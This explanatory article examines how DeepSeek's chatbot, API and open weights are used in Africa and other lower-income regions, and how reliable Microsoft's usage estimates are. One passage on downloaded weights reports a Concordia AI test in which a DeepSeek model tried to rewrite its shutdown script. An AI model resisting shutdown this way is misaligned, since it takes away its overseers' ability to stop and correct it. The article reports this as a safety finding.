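# DeepSeek's use outside China, especially in Africa and other lower-income regions

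## What DeepSeek offers and how it reaches users abroad

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that develops large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It runs a free chatbot, sells access to its models by the request, and publishes the models' weights (their trained numerical parameters) so that anyone can download and run them. In January 2026 Microsoft reported that DeepSeek was gaining users across Africa and in countries where American AI services face restrictions. Disputes followed over how many people in lower-income countries use it, why they choose it, and whether its spread gives China influence. A student who types into the app has a very different relationship with the company from a firm that runs a downloaded copy on its own server, and the student is much easier to count. People on all sides of these disputes tend to describe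 both as "using DeepSeek."

### The company and its models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had helped start. Press reports, including OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Surge in Africa Reveals China’s AI Power Grab*, usually call High-Flyer the parent company, but that description is now somewhat dated. In November 2026 DeepSeek registered a second round of new capital from 31 partners, including the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *#DeepSeek 新聞*, the DeepSeek news page of the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網.

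Few people outside the AI field had heard of DeepSeek before January 2025. That month it launched a phone app, and five days later it released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT License, a permissive software licence.

DeepSeek released its newest main model, V4.1-Flash-1017, on 17 October 2026 on its website, app and API, a paid service that lets developers' software send requests to a model on DeepSeek's servers (DeepSeek, 2026). The model is a revision of V4.1-Flash, which launched in September with 552 billion parameters (DeepSeek, 2026). It uses only about 8 billion of these at a time when reading and 16 billion when writing. This design, called a mixture of experts, keeps the computation needed for each answer low. DeepSeek released an older model, V4-Pro, in August and offered it to app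 users as "Expert Mode" (DeepSeek, 2026).

DeepSeek bills developers by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. Outside peak hours, V4.1-Flash costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Input that repeats text DeepSeek has recently processed costs $0.003 per million tokens. All these rates double at peak times, which Morph (2026), a vendor of developer tools, lists as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays. The second window runs from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. in Nairobi and Addis Ababa, so East African businesses pay the higher rate for much of the working morning.

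### Three routes to the same model

People abroad can use DeepSeek's models through the free chatbot, through a paid API, or by running the weights themselves. The table below lists the API in two rows because developers can buy access from DeepSeek or from a cloud company that hosts a copy of the model.

| Route | Who pays | Where the data go | Who can change it or switch it off | What an outsider can observe |
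|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot | DeepSeek bears the cost | DeepSeek's servers in China | DeepSeek | Site visits, app downloads, some device telemetry |
| API from DeepSeek | The developer, usually in advance | The developer's server, then DeepSeek | DeepSeek | The developer's product, but not the model behind it |
| API from a cloud company | The developer | The cloud company's data centre | The cloud company | Very little, unless the cloud company publishes figures |
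| Downloaded weights | The firm that runs them | The firm's own or rented machines | The firm | At most, a download |

Imagine a student in Addis Ababa, Hana, who uses DeepSeek's chatbot app to revise for a chemistry exam. She signs up with an email address and pays only for her mobile data. DeepSeek's privacy policy (2026) names its Hangzhou company as the controller of the service and states that it will "directly collect, process and store" personal data in the People's Republic of China. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question*, a legal analysis of the European case, notes that users' text goes directly to the Chinese company, without passing through a local subsidiary. Hana can turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" if she does not want DeepSeek to use her chats to develop its technology, but they still go to the same servers.

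Hana also has no control over which model answers her or how long it remains available. Under its terms of use, DeepSeek (2026) may modify, suspend or end its services, and it does not guarantee that they will stay available in any particular country. However, her use of DeepSeek is the easiest kind to detect, because the app store records her download and her mobile operator can see that her phone connects to DeepSeek. If she opens the website on a Windows laptop, the visit may also be included in the telemetry (usage data that software sends back to its maker) that Microsoft uses for its estimates.

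A Nairobi start-up could use DeepSeek's API to answer farmers' questions by text message. When a farmer asked about maize blight, the start-up's server would add some instructions, forward the question to DeepSeek, and text back the answer. If a typical exchange takes 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, 100,000 exchanges cost $45 off-peak and $90 at peak. DeepSeek deducts the money from the developer's prepaid balance, according to its *Models & Pricing* page.

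The farmer has no contract with DeepSeek and may never have heard of it. In its developer terms, DeepSeek (2025) requires the start-up to tell end users how their data are handled and to have a legal basis, such as consent, for passing the data on. DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it stores data in China. That policy does not cover the farmers, but their messages probably go there too. The developer terms also place disputes under mainland Chinese law and bar use of the API in any country under comprehensive sanctions, which matters when interpreting figures for those countries.

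The start-up depends on DeepSeek's decisions from week to week. When DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September 2026, it retired the previous Flash model and redirected requests for it to the new one. It also announced that all V4-Pro requests would go to V4.1-Flash from 14 September, which gave developers four days to check whether products they had tested on V4-Pro would still work. According to Morph, DeepSeek then dropped that plan and kept V4-Pro. DeepSeek also changes its prices. It charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro in July 2026, and by October the off-peak rate was $1.98.

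Outsiders can see little of this use. The farmers' phones connect to the start-up or the phone company, never to DeepSeek, so counts of visits to DeepSeek's website or app miss them. The undercount may be growing, because outside developers can now offer the functions of DeepSeek's app under any name. According to 鉅亨網, DeepSeek opened these functions, such as web search, file reading and speech, to developers in November 2026, and they can now build something close to a copy of the official app.

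The start-up could instead buy access to the same model from a cloud company. Huawei, which has promoted DeepSeek to African technology executives, sells hosted access to it in South Africa alongside other Chinese models, as its sales director explains in ITWeb's *Huawei Cloud introduces MaaS to SA developers*. If Huawei runs its own copy of the weights, the farmers' questions go to Huawei and need not reach DeepSeek. Huawei has had data centres in South Africa since 2019, according to ITWeb, and has since added a group of them in Cairo, which it advertises in ITWeb's *Huawei Cloud expands footprint to lead new era of African digitisation*. The model may still run outside Africa, so a start-up that cares where it runs should get the location in writing.

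Anyone may offer DeepSeek's weights as a service, so the host need not be Chinese. OpenRouter, an American marketplace, passes requests on to many hosts. *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026), from the price tracker overfeed.news, recorded six price changes for V4.1-Flash-1017 there between 17 and 26 November. On the 24th the model cost $0.03 for input and $0.20 for output; two days later it was back at $0.15 and $0.60, DeepSeek's own off-peak rate. The likeliest explanation is that rival hosts sometimes undercut DeepSeek, which they can do because it releases its weights.

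The third user is an insurance company in Accra that wants to summarise medical claims without letting them leave the building. Its engineers download the weights of V4.1-Flash-1017 from Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models, or from its Chinese counterpart, ModelScope. On the download page, DeepSeek lists the MIT License and gives commands for starting the model on one's own machine. The resulting server and DeepSeek's paid API both accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so a firm that starts with the paid API and later brings the model in-house can keep most of its software and change the address to which it sends requests.

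The main obstacle is hardware. The model's 552 billion parameters fill about 550 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, the precision of the published files, and processing text takes more. A good laptop has perhaps 32 gigabytes. The mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation for each token but not the number of parameters the firm has to store. The insurer must therefore buy or rent a server with several specialised chips and employ someone who can keep it running. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek slightly widened the choice of chips by releasing the code with which it runs V4.1 on Huawei's Ascend processors, an alternative to the American-designed Nvidia chips that most of the industry uses.

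In return, the insurer gets a model that DeepSeek cannot alter, reprice or switch off. If the insurer rents its server, the hosting company could cut off access, but the insurer could run its copy elsewhere. Outsiders can see almost nothing of this use. Hugging Face displays public counts, such as the 913 "likes" for V4.1-Flash-1017, but outsiders can't tell from them whether a given copy is unused or serves ten employees or ten thousand customers.

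The insurer also becomes responsible for filtering what goes into and comes out of the model, which DeepSeek does for Hana. A hosted service can apply such filters, but they aren't included with the downloaded weights, as 刘 (2026) points out in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The research group Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

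This route may also narrow. A policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 requires one approval for hosting a model and a separate one for releasing its weights. 刘 describes three tiers. A model weaker than the current best open-weight model can be released after ordinary safety tests. One that equals or beats it also needs further risk analysis and the consent of an internal ethics committee. If a model is level with the leading closed systems, DeepSeek must also find that the remaining risk is far enough below its own red lines. The app and the API could therefore run a model whose weights the insurer cannot download. The policy does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

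### Open weights and the MIT License

DeepSeek often calls its approach "open-source", including in its explanation of how it trains its models. "Open weights" is more exact, because the weights are what DeepSeek releases. In ordinary software, anyone who has the source code, the text that programmers write, can inspect the program and rebuild it. A language model's weights are closer to the finished product. To rebuild the model, an outsider would need the training data and the code that processed them. DeepSeek does not publish the data and describes them only in general terms, as web pages and e-books, or as public and licensed material. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scores the company zero on disclosing how it acquired them. With the weights, the Accra insurer can change how the model behaves, but it cannot look up how much Twi or Swahili text DeepSeek used, or what DeepSeek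 removed.

The MIT License lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the model, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. The Nairobi start-up could fine-tune the weights (train them further) on Swahili farming advice and sell the result under its own brand, without paying DeepSeek a fee or publishing its changes. The licence has no clause that lets DeepSeek withdraw it. The model comes with no warranty, so the start-up could not hold DeepSeek responsible if the model gave a farmer bad advice.

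These freedoms apply only to the weights. For the app and other hosted services, DeepSeek grants only a "revocable, non-transferable, and non-exclusive right" of use.

### Government restrictions

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release, mostly over the data the app sends to China. By early 2025, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked the app or banned it from government devices, and NASA and the US Navy had told their staff not to use it. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful, seeking its removal from their German stores. In November 2026, the Trump administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, 鉅亨網 reported, citing Reuters.

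It is less clear how governments in lower-income regions have responded. India's finance ministry told its staff in January 2025 to keep AI tools off office computers, but it named both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, so the rule was more about confidential documents than about China. CSIS named no African or Latin American governments, but its list covers only the first weeks after R1's release and is weak evidence of what those governments have done since.

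Most of these measures target the app. Banning it from government phones stops a civil servant from using it as Hana does, but does little about the Nairobi start-up's service. The civil servant could put the same question to the same model there without knowing that the service runs on DeepSeek.

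## How widely DeepSeek is used in lower-income countries

According to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), DeepSeek's popularity is "surging" across Africa, where use is two to four times as high as in other regions. Bright Simons, vice-president of the Ghanaian think-tank IMANI, accepts that Africans turn to cheap open models, including Chinese ones. But he sees no "scientifically rigorous way" to determine whether DeepSeek is forging ahead there, as quoted in the Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (2026).

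Microsoft is one of the few companies with usage data from most countries, so most claims about DeepSeek's use in Africa are based on its estimates. Microsoft also has a stake in the results, since it sells a rival chatbot, Copilot. Its president, Brad Smith, used the estimates to warn of Chinese competition.

### Microsoft's market share figures

Microsoft put DeepSeek's share of AI use in the second half of 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. For all other countries, it gave only a map shaded in bands from "5% or less" to "more than 25%".

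News reports give conflicting figures for some of the other countries. The Financial Times put DeepSeek's market share at 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe, while the Associated Press put it between 11% and 14% in both countries, as well as in Uganda and Niger. The AP story, which ClickOrlando published as *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, also gave about 25% for Iran and 23% for Syria. Both news organisations attributed their figures to Microsoft.

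The Financial Times and Associated Press figures for Ethiopia and Zimbabwe differ by more than rounding can explain. Microsoft's text and country table give no DeepSeek figure for either country. The shading on the map could show which source is right, since the Financial Times' numbers belong in the 16–20% band and the Associated Press range in the 11–15% band. The Financial Times' numbers are slightly more likely to be right because they are more exact and come with a ranking of the ten largest DeepSeek markets from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab.

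By either set of numbers, other companies' products account for at least four-fifths of AI use in Ethiopia. This is hard to reconcile with an October 2025 Bloomberg headline, which Microsoft cites, that DeepSeek "Is Beating Out OpenAI and Google in Africa".

### How Microsoft estimates AI use

Few people in poor countries use generative AI, so a market share there is a share of a small total. Microsoft estimates that total as AI User Share, the percentage of a country's people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion*, by Misra, Wang and colleagues, explains the calculation.

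Microsoft starts with Windows computers whose users have agreed to send it diagnostic data, and looks for visits to 19 AI sites and apps. The list includes ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek, but omits Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance and one of the most popular in China. If Microsoft used the same list to calculate market shares, its 89% figure for DeepSeek's share in China is too high.

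The paper then excludes anyone with less than 90 minutes of use in a month. It is a little unclear about what counts as use, but it probably means general computer or browser time, because the stated worry is that infrequent users would lower the AI figures. If so, someone who borrows a laptop for an hour a month would not be counted.

In some countries few users agree to share data. Where the sharing rate is below the global average, Misra and colleagues mix the country's own result with the worldwide one:

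adjusted share = w × country's share + (1 − w) × global average

Here w is the country's sharing rate divided by the average sharing rate. If people in a country share data half as often as average, w is 0.5. A raw result of 10% and a global average of 20% would then give an adjusted result of 15%.

Misra and colleagues next adjust for people without computers. They estimate the number of PCs and tablets per working-age person and convert it to a scale that starts at 0.1 for the country with the fewest. The scale starts at 0.1 because results for countries with few devices would otherwise look unrealistically low.

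Finally, they add phone users. They take the ratio of phone to desktop web traffic from StatCounter, a web analytics company, and assume that AI use follows the same ratio. They also subtract an estimate of how many people use AI on both.

Suppose that 20% of Windows users in a very poor country use AI and that the country is at the bottom of the device scale, which is 0.1. Multiplying the two gives 2% of working-age people. If phone traffic is 2.5 times desktop traffic, phones add 5%, and the total is 6.9% after a small deduction for overlap. But if only 3% of people there had a computer, the same calculation without the 0.1 floor would give 2.1%. Much of the estimate for such a country comes from assumptions about people Microsoft can't observe.

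### Where the method is weakest for DeepSeek

Misra and colleagues warn that they have limited data for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft reports some of the highest DeepSeek shares in those three countries.

Ethiopia had too little traffic for its own estimate, so Misra and colleagues pooled it with Burundi, Eritrea, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda. All eight have the same AI User Share, 6.8% for the second half of 2025. Microsoft also has no separate estimate for Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, which has the same 9.3% share as Ghana and ten other West African countries.

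Microsoft apparently calculated DeepSeek's market share for individual countries even where it considered the data too thin for their AI User Share. The Financial Times' ranking lists Ethiopia and Eritrea separately, with Zimbabwe between them. Estimates from such small samples can vary widely by chance, and Microsoft gives no margins of error for them.

Phones matter even more for DeepSeek than for AI in general. Hana, the student in Addis Ababa, uses DeepSeek on her phone, and Microsoft can only infer her use from that of people with Windows laptops, who are probably richer and more likely to be at work. The Associated Press reported, in a story on ClickOrlando, that DeepSeek was more prevalent in many places where it was the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones. If so, an estimate based on Windows computers could be too low. It could also be too high, for instance if the few Ethiopians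 with laptops include many programmers who like DeepSeek for coding.

Like other counts of site visits, Microsoft's also misses products built on the API and downloaded copies.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek's "market share" is a share of users, visits or time. Misra and colleagues define AI User Share carefully but do not define DeepSeek's market share, and the January report gives no formula for it. If 18 of every 100 AI users in Addis Ababa opened DeepSeek once a month and ChatGPT every day, DeepSeek would reach 18% of users but have a tiny share of visits.

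### From market share to people

If market share means share of users, multiplying it by AI User Share gives the percentage of working-age people who use DeepSeek. For Ethiopia, 18% of 6.8% is about 1.2%. The table below shows the same calculation for other countries, using Microsoft's AI User Share for the second half of 2025.

| Country | AI User Share | DeepSeek market share | Working-age people using DeepSeek |
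|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16.3% | 89% | 14.5% |
| Belarus | 8.4% | 56% | 4.7% |
| Russia | 8.0% | 43% | 3.4% |
| Cuba | 6.1% | 49% | 3.0% |
| Iran | 10.7% | about 25% | 2.7% |
| Syria | 7.1% | about 23% | 1.6% |
| Zimbabwe, Financial Times | 7.6% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Zimbabwe, Associated Press | 7.6% | 11–14% | 0.8–1.1% |
| Ethiopia, Financial Times | 6.8% | 18% | 1.2% |
| Ethiopia, Associated Press | 6.8% | 11–14% | 0.7–1.0% |

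The two news organisations disagree about whether roughly 1 in 80 or 1 in 130 working-age Ethiopians uses DeepSeek. The decimals are more precise than the data support, but the order of magnitude is informative.

Microsoft does not explain whether its "two to four times" claim compares market shares or numbers of users. If it compares market shares, DeepSeek could have a high share in Africa without an unusually large number of users there. In the Global North, Microsoft's term for the mostly richer countries, 24.7% of working-age people used AI in the second half of 2025. In a country with that level of use, DeepSeek would need only 5% of the market to reach 1.2% of working-age people, the same as in Ethiopia. DeepSeek may therefore be much more popular among AI users in Ethiopia than in Germany without having more users per head.

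### Whether DeepSeek brought in new users

Microsoft also claims that DeepSeek helped more people in the Global South (the mostly lower-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) start using AI. But DeepSeek could instead have drawn people away from ChatGPT, and its market share would look the same in both cases.

The best evidence for new users comes from China. Misra and colleagues compared AI User Share in China and the United States, using a three-month rolling average. China's share rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released its model in January 2025 and remained higher, while the US share stayed near 25%. They describe a worldwide acceleration, but they show such a jump only for China, not for any African country. China is also unusual because ChatGPT is not officially available there.

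Meanwhile, the gap between the Global North and South has grown. The first-quarter 2026 figures are from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft published the second-quarter figures in September, and those given here are from the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
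|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

This seems to count against the idea that DeepSeek widened access, but it doesn't refute it. AI use in the Global South rose throughout, and it might have risen less without DeepSeek. The divergence is also smaller in relative terms than in percentage points. Over the whole period, use grew by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South, so the South's rate fell from 57% to 56% of the North's. The series also begins after DeepSeek's launch, so it has no earlier baseline for comparison.

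A better test is whether AI use grew faster in countries where DeepSeek is popular, and the results are mixed. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, AI User Share grew by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia, against about 18% in the Global South as a whole. All three are on Microsoft's list of the fifteen economies where AI use grew fastest, although the data for Iran and Russia are thin. The list includes no African country. From the first half of 2025 to the second, use grew by about 6% in the pooled region that includes Ethiopia and 10% in Zimbabwe, compared with an average of 8% in the Global South. DeepSeek may well have brought in new users where American services are restricted, but there is little sign so far that it has done so in Africa.

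Microsoft could test this properly. It has monthly data, and could publish the same before-and-after chart for East Africa that it published for China.

It also hasn't updated DeepSeek's market share. Neither the main text of the first-quarter report nor IT之家's summary of the second-quarter report includes a figure for it. The January figures describe 2025, before DeepSeek released any of the models it now offers.

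### Other counts of visits and downloads

The closest to an independent check by country comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Conversable Economist's *US China Competition for AI Markets* (2026) describes how RAND's Austin Horng-En Wang and Kyle Siler-Evans tracked monthly visits from 135 countries to the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services. Their data don't depend on Windows users' consent, but they end in May 2025, so they can't confirm Microsoft's shares for the second half of that year. They too exclude downloaded models.

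StatCounter's numbers are very different from Microsoft's. In a post on chatbots in Africa, Voronoi (2026), a site for data graphics, quotes StatCounter's market shares for February 2026 as 79.2% for ChatGPT, 8.83% for Gemini and 0.01% for DeepSeek. That last figure is less than a thousandth of the share either news organisation reported for Ethiopia.

The two companies count different things. StatCounter counts clicks from chatbots through to websites that carry its tracking code. When Hana asks DeepSeek to explain a chemical reaction and reads the answer, she clicks on nothing, so StatCounter doesn't count her. If DeepSeek's app hides where a click came from, StatCounter would miss her even if she followed a link. So 0.01% is almost certainly far too low an estimate of use. ChatGPT's huge lead is more believable, and Microsoft's figures are consistent with it.

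Click Vision, crediting the data site Business of Apps, reports that downloads of DeepSeek's app fell from 83 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 13 million in the first quarter of 2026. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because they count new installations, and the number of users can hold steady or grow while downloads fall. In January 2026, DeepSeek still had the fourth-largest number of monthly app users among chatbots, behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, according to Similarweb data that Surfshark used. But the steep fall in downloads makes it less likely that the app is growing rapidly in large new markets.

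According to Click Vision's breakdown by country, China accounts for about 32% of DeepSeek app downloads, followed by Russia at 9%, India at 6%, the United States at 5%, and Pakistan, Brazil and Indonesia at 3% each. No African country is in the top nine, partly because of differences in population. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that most of DeepSeek's app users in lower-income countries live in Asia. India alone may have more users than any African country, even if DeepSeek's share of the Indian market is small.

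A household survey could settle much of this by asking people which chatbots they use and on what device. It would count phone users directly and show whether DeepSeek was their first chatbot. Misra and colleagues note that surveys like the Pew Research Center's, which asks Americans about ChatGPT, are scarce outside the United States. Simons is therefore right that nobody has a rigorous measure of DeepSeek's progress in Africa. Microsoft's data are good enough to show that DeepSeek does unusually well in Belarus and Cuba, but too weak to rank African countries or to show whether DeepSeek's use there has surged or remains modest.

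### What developers use

*Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026), an article by China's state news agency, Xinhua, summarises a New York Times analysis of two of the platforms where developers find AI models. Chinese models accounted for about half of use on OpenRouter, the American marketplace for API access, up from less than a quarter a year earlier. On Hugging Face, 19 of the 25 most-downloaded open systems were Chinese.

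These figures are much higher than any for chatbots. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Models Reportedly Hit ~15% Global Share in Nov. 2025* (2026) reports Nikkei's estimate that Chinese companies had about 15% of the global generative AI market in November 2025, up from about 1% a year before. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to compare models and switch between them, and it misses those who buy directly from OpenAI or Google, so half of its usage represents far less than half of the market. Hugging Face's rankings are also flawed, because a company's software may download the same model again each time it starts a new server.

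Both figures also cover the whole world and every Chinese model developer, including Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete with DeepSeek's. Chinese models' share could therefore rise while DeepSeek's own share fell, or without any new customers in Africa. At most, data from the two platforms show that developers who are free to choose often choose a Chinese model. African developers can use the same platforms, so some of them probably choose Chinese models too.

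Some Kenyan companies use DeepSeek in working products. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports that the technology company Qhala began experimenting with DeepSeek in 2024 and put more systems into operation after the release of R1. The team behind JibuDocs, a tool that extracts and summarises information from documents, uses both DeepSeek and Qwen. Michael Michie, who runs the Nairobi start-up EverseTech, said that most of his clients choose a Chinese model. Xinhua has an interest in publishing such stories, and a handful of firms can't show how common the practice is.

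## Why users and developers choose DeepSeek

A Kenyan software firm and a student with a phone choose DeepSeek for different reasons, but most explanations of its spread treat them together. One explanation is that the chatbot is free, the API is cheap, and anyone may modify the weights. Another is that American companies don't serve some countries, and people in others struggle to pay them. A third is that Chinese companies, above all Huawei, promote DeepSeek and install it on phones. Microsoft gives all of these reasons except installation on phones.

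### Why people use the chatbot

DeepSeek sells no subscription to chatbot users. Microsoft argues that this removed a cost barrier, because Western models require "credit cards or paid upgrades". That is misleading, since ChatGPT and Gemini also have free versions. Microsoft cites no data of its own for the claim, only a comparison of DeepSeek and ChatGPT on Exploding Topics, a website about trends.

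A stronger argument that price attracts users is based on what they get for free. In January 2025 DeepSeek gave every user R1, while OpenAI kept its comparable reasoning model, o1, for subscribers who paid at least $20 a month. ChatGPT's free version also limits how much people can use its better models. If Hana, the student in Addis Ababa, reaches that limit the night before her chemistry exam, she can pay, wait or open DeepSeek. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that R1 overturned the assumption that advanced AI would remain out of reach for Africa, India and other poorer regions. But OpenAI gave free users a reasoning model within two weeks of R1's release, so this advantage better explains the rush to try DeepSeek than its later use.

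If price were the main reason, DeepSeek's market share should be highest in the poorest countries. *China's DeepSeek*, an article in the newsletter Underreported China, sorts countries into bands by their shading on Microsoft's map. The table gives examples from each band.

| DeepSeek market share | Examples |
|---|---|
| Above 25% | China, Belarus, Cuba, Russia |
| 21–25% | Iran, Syria, Afghanistan, Myanmar |
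| 16–20% | Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Yemen, Iraq |
| 11–15% | Kenya, South Africa, Malawi, Uganda, Venezuela |
| 6–10% | Nigeria, Ghana, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Spain, Canada |

Ethiopia's and Zimbabwe's placing supports the Financial Times' figures for those countries over the Associated Press's. This evidence may not be fully independent, because the newsletter quotes the same 18% and 17%.

Restrictions explain the top of the table well. The Associated Press story on ClickOrlando lists Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus among the places where American services face restrictions or foreign technology is hard to get, and OpenAI does not officially offer ChatGPT in China. But DeepSeek's competitors still have about three-quarters of the Iranian market, presumably because many people get around the blocks. DeepSeek bars developers in comprehensively sanctioned countries from its API, so its appeal there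 must come mainly from the chatbot and the downloadable weights.

Restrictions on American services don't explain DeepSeek's use in Kenya or Canada. It has more than 5% of the market in both countries, although Kenyan technology firms build on Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and Canadians can use all the main American chatbots. Price alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's use either. Nigeria and Bangladesh are in the same market-share band as Spain and Canada, and South Africa is in the same band as Malawi, one of the world's poorest countries.

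The reasons for DeepSeek's use in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe are less clear. Microsoft includes Africa among the regions where American services face restrictions or access to foreign technology is limited, but it doesn't name the African countries or services it means. DeepSeek's share in Ethiopia is modest, so most AI users there can evidently reach some other company's product, though Iran shows that this doesn't rule out a block. Some people may also be able to open ChatGPT but have no bank card that works for a foreign subscription. A mixture of price and access is the most plausible explanation for these countries, but market shares don't show how much each contributes.

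### Huawei's promotion

In 2025, Harrison Li, chief solutions architect for Huawei Cloud in sub-Saharan Africa, pitched DeepSeek to executives from across the continent at the Nairobi headquarters of the Kenyan technology company Qhala. He argued that DeepSeek could match OpenAI for a fraction of the cost and run on less expensive hardware, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted by OODA Loop. Huawei was bundling access to DeepSeek with its own storage and cloud computing. The Bloomberg podcast *Why African Startups Are Embracing DeepSeek* described the offer as a bid for an early foothold among African start-ups.

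For a firm that already keeps its records with Huawei, such a bundle avoids the need to find a second supplier and move the data. Many firms may be in that position. In Bloomberg's interview *Gitau*, Shikoh Gitau, Qhala's chief executive, estimated that Huawei runs 60 to 70% of Africa's data centres. *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (张, 2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that Huawei built the Kenyan government's data centre at Konza, a planned technology city, with a Chinese loan, and that M-Pesa, Kenya's main mobile payment system, also runs on Huawei technology.

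Huawei held a similar event in Johannesburg in May 2025, a workshop on DeepSeek for South African organisations. Its staff explained how to fine-tune R1 and connect it to a company's own documents. Huawei's account of the day, ITWeb's *Huawei Cloud + DeepSeek set to transform SA organisations* (2025), includes success stories about two Chinese AI companies and a Chinese travel group. It includes none about African customers, which suggests Huawei may not have had a satisfied one by then.

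These events show that Huawei promoted DeepSeek to businesses, but they don't establish Microsoft's claim that the promotion increased chatbot use. Microsoft's telemetry can record that someone opened DeepSeek's website but not why, and Microsoft's source for Huawei's role is the same Bloomberg reporting. A company that rents DeepSeek from Huawei Cloud would not appear in Microsoft's figures. Li's talk also didn't prompt Qhala to try DeepSeek, since Qhala had already begun experimenting with it.

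The claim that DeepSeek is the default chatbot on Huawei phones has even less support. It comes from one unsourced sentence in the Associated Press story, and Microsoft's report does not mention phone defaults. The newsletter Underreported China came across the claim on a Wall Street Journal podcast, looked for its origin and found nothing clearer than the Associated Press sentence. It also found that Xiaomi and Oppo, which sell far more phones worldwide than Huawei, appear to favour Google's Gemini on the models they sell abroad.

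Huawei's share of phones also limits how much of DeepSeek's use a default could explain. Underreported China puts that share at "at least 6 percent" in sub-Saharan Africa. If the true figure is near 6%, and every AI user with a Huawei phone used DeepSeek but nobody else did, DeepSeek would reach about 6% of AI users. Its share in Ethiopia is two to three times that. New Huawei phones have also come without Google's apps since 2019 because of American export controls, so some Huawei owners might choose DeepSeek because Gemini is harder to get, whether or not Huawei installs it.

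Someone could settle this by buying the Huawei models on sale in Addis Ababa, Harare and Nairobi and checking which assistant they come with.

### What developers save

Developers pay for every token or every hour of computing, so price matters more to them than to Hana. The most quoted example is JibuDocs, a Kenyan tool that turns paper legal records into a searchable database. Its co-founder Sentai Simons adapted a Chinese open model using about a million legal files and spent roughly $25,000 on development and maintenance. He estimated that a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude would have cost over $1 million. In Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026), he calls this the difference between having a business and not having one.

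That is a ratio of at least 40 to 1, far above the usual price gap. The researchers Nagle and Yue tracked use of OpenRouter from May to September 2025. According to MIT Sloan, closed models there cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, a ratio of about 8 to 1.

If each of Simons's files has 10,000 tokens, or about 15 pages, processing all of them once would take 10 billion tokens. That would cost $18,600 at the average closed price and $2,300 at the average open one. JibuDocs would have to process every file 54 times to spend $1 million at the closed price. That is possible, since the model might have to process dozens of files to answer one lawyer's question, and lawyers would ask many questions. The files could also be longer, or Simons could have had one of Anthropic's more expensive models in mind. Neither Xinhua nor 张 gives a breakdown, so the $1 million is best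 read as a founder's rough guess about a system that was never built.

It is also unclear how much of the saving is due to DeepSeek. Simons's team also uses Alibaba's Qwen, and neither account names the model behind the $25,000 system. 张 gives the system's size as about 140 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters would take up that much space at two bytes per parameter, but the figure may also include the documents.

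Simons compared a Chinese open model with an American closed one. The comparison did not include an American open model, which would also have been free to download and customise. Such models are becoming easier to get in Africa. *Cassava Brings Nvidia's Open AI Models to Businesses Across Africa* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that Cassava Technologies, an African technology company, began offering businesses API access to Nvidia's open models in October 2026. The JibuDocs case is good evidence that open weights can make a business viable, but it only weakly supports the claim that the weights have to be Chinese.

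Developers don't always choose the cheapest model either. In Nagle and Yue's data, closed models accounted for almost 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue, so many developers evidently thought them worth eight times the price of open models. Usage on OpenRouter has since shifted towards Chinese models.

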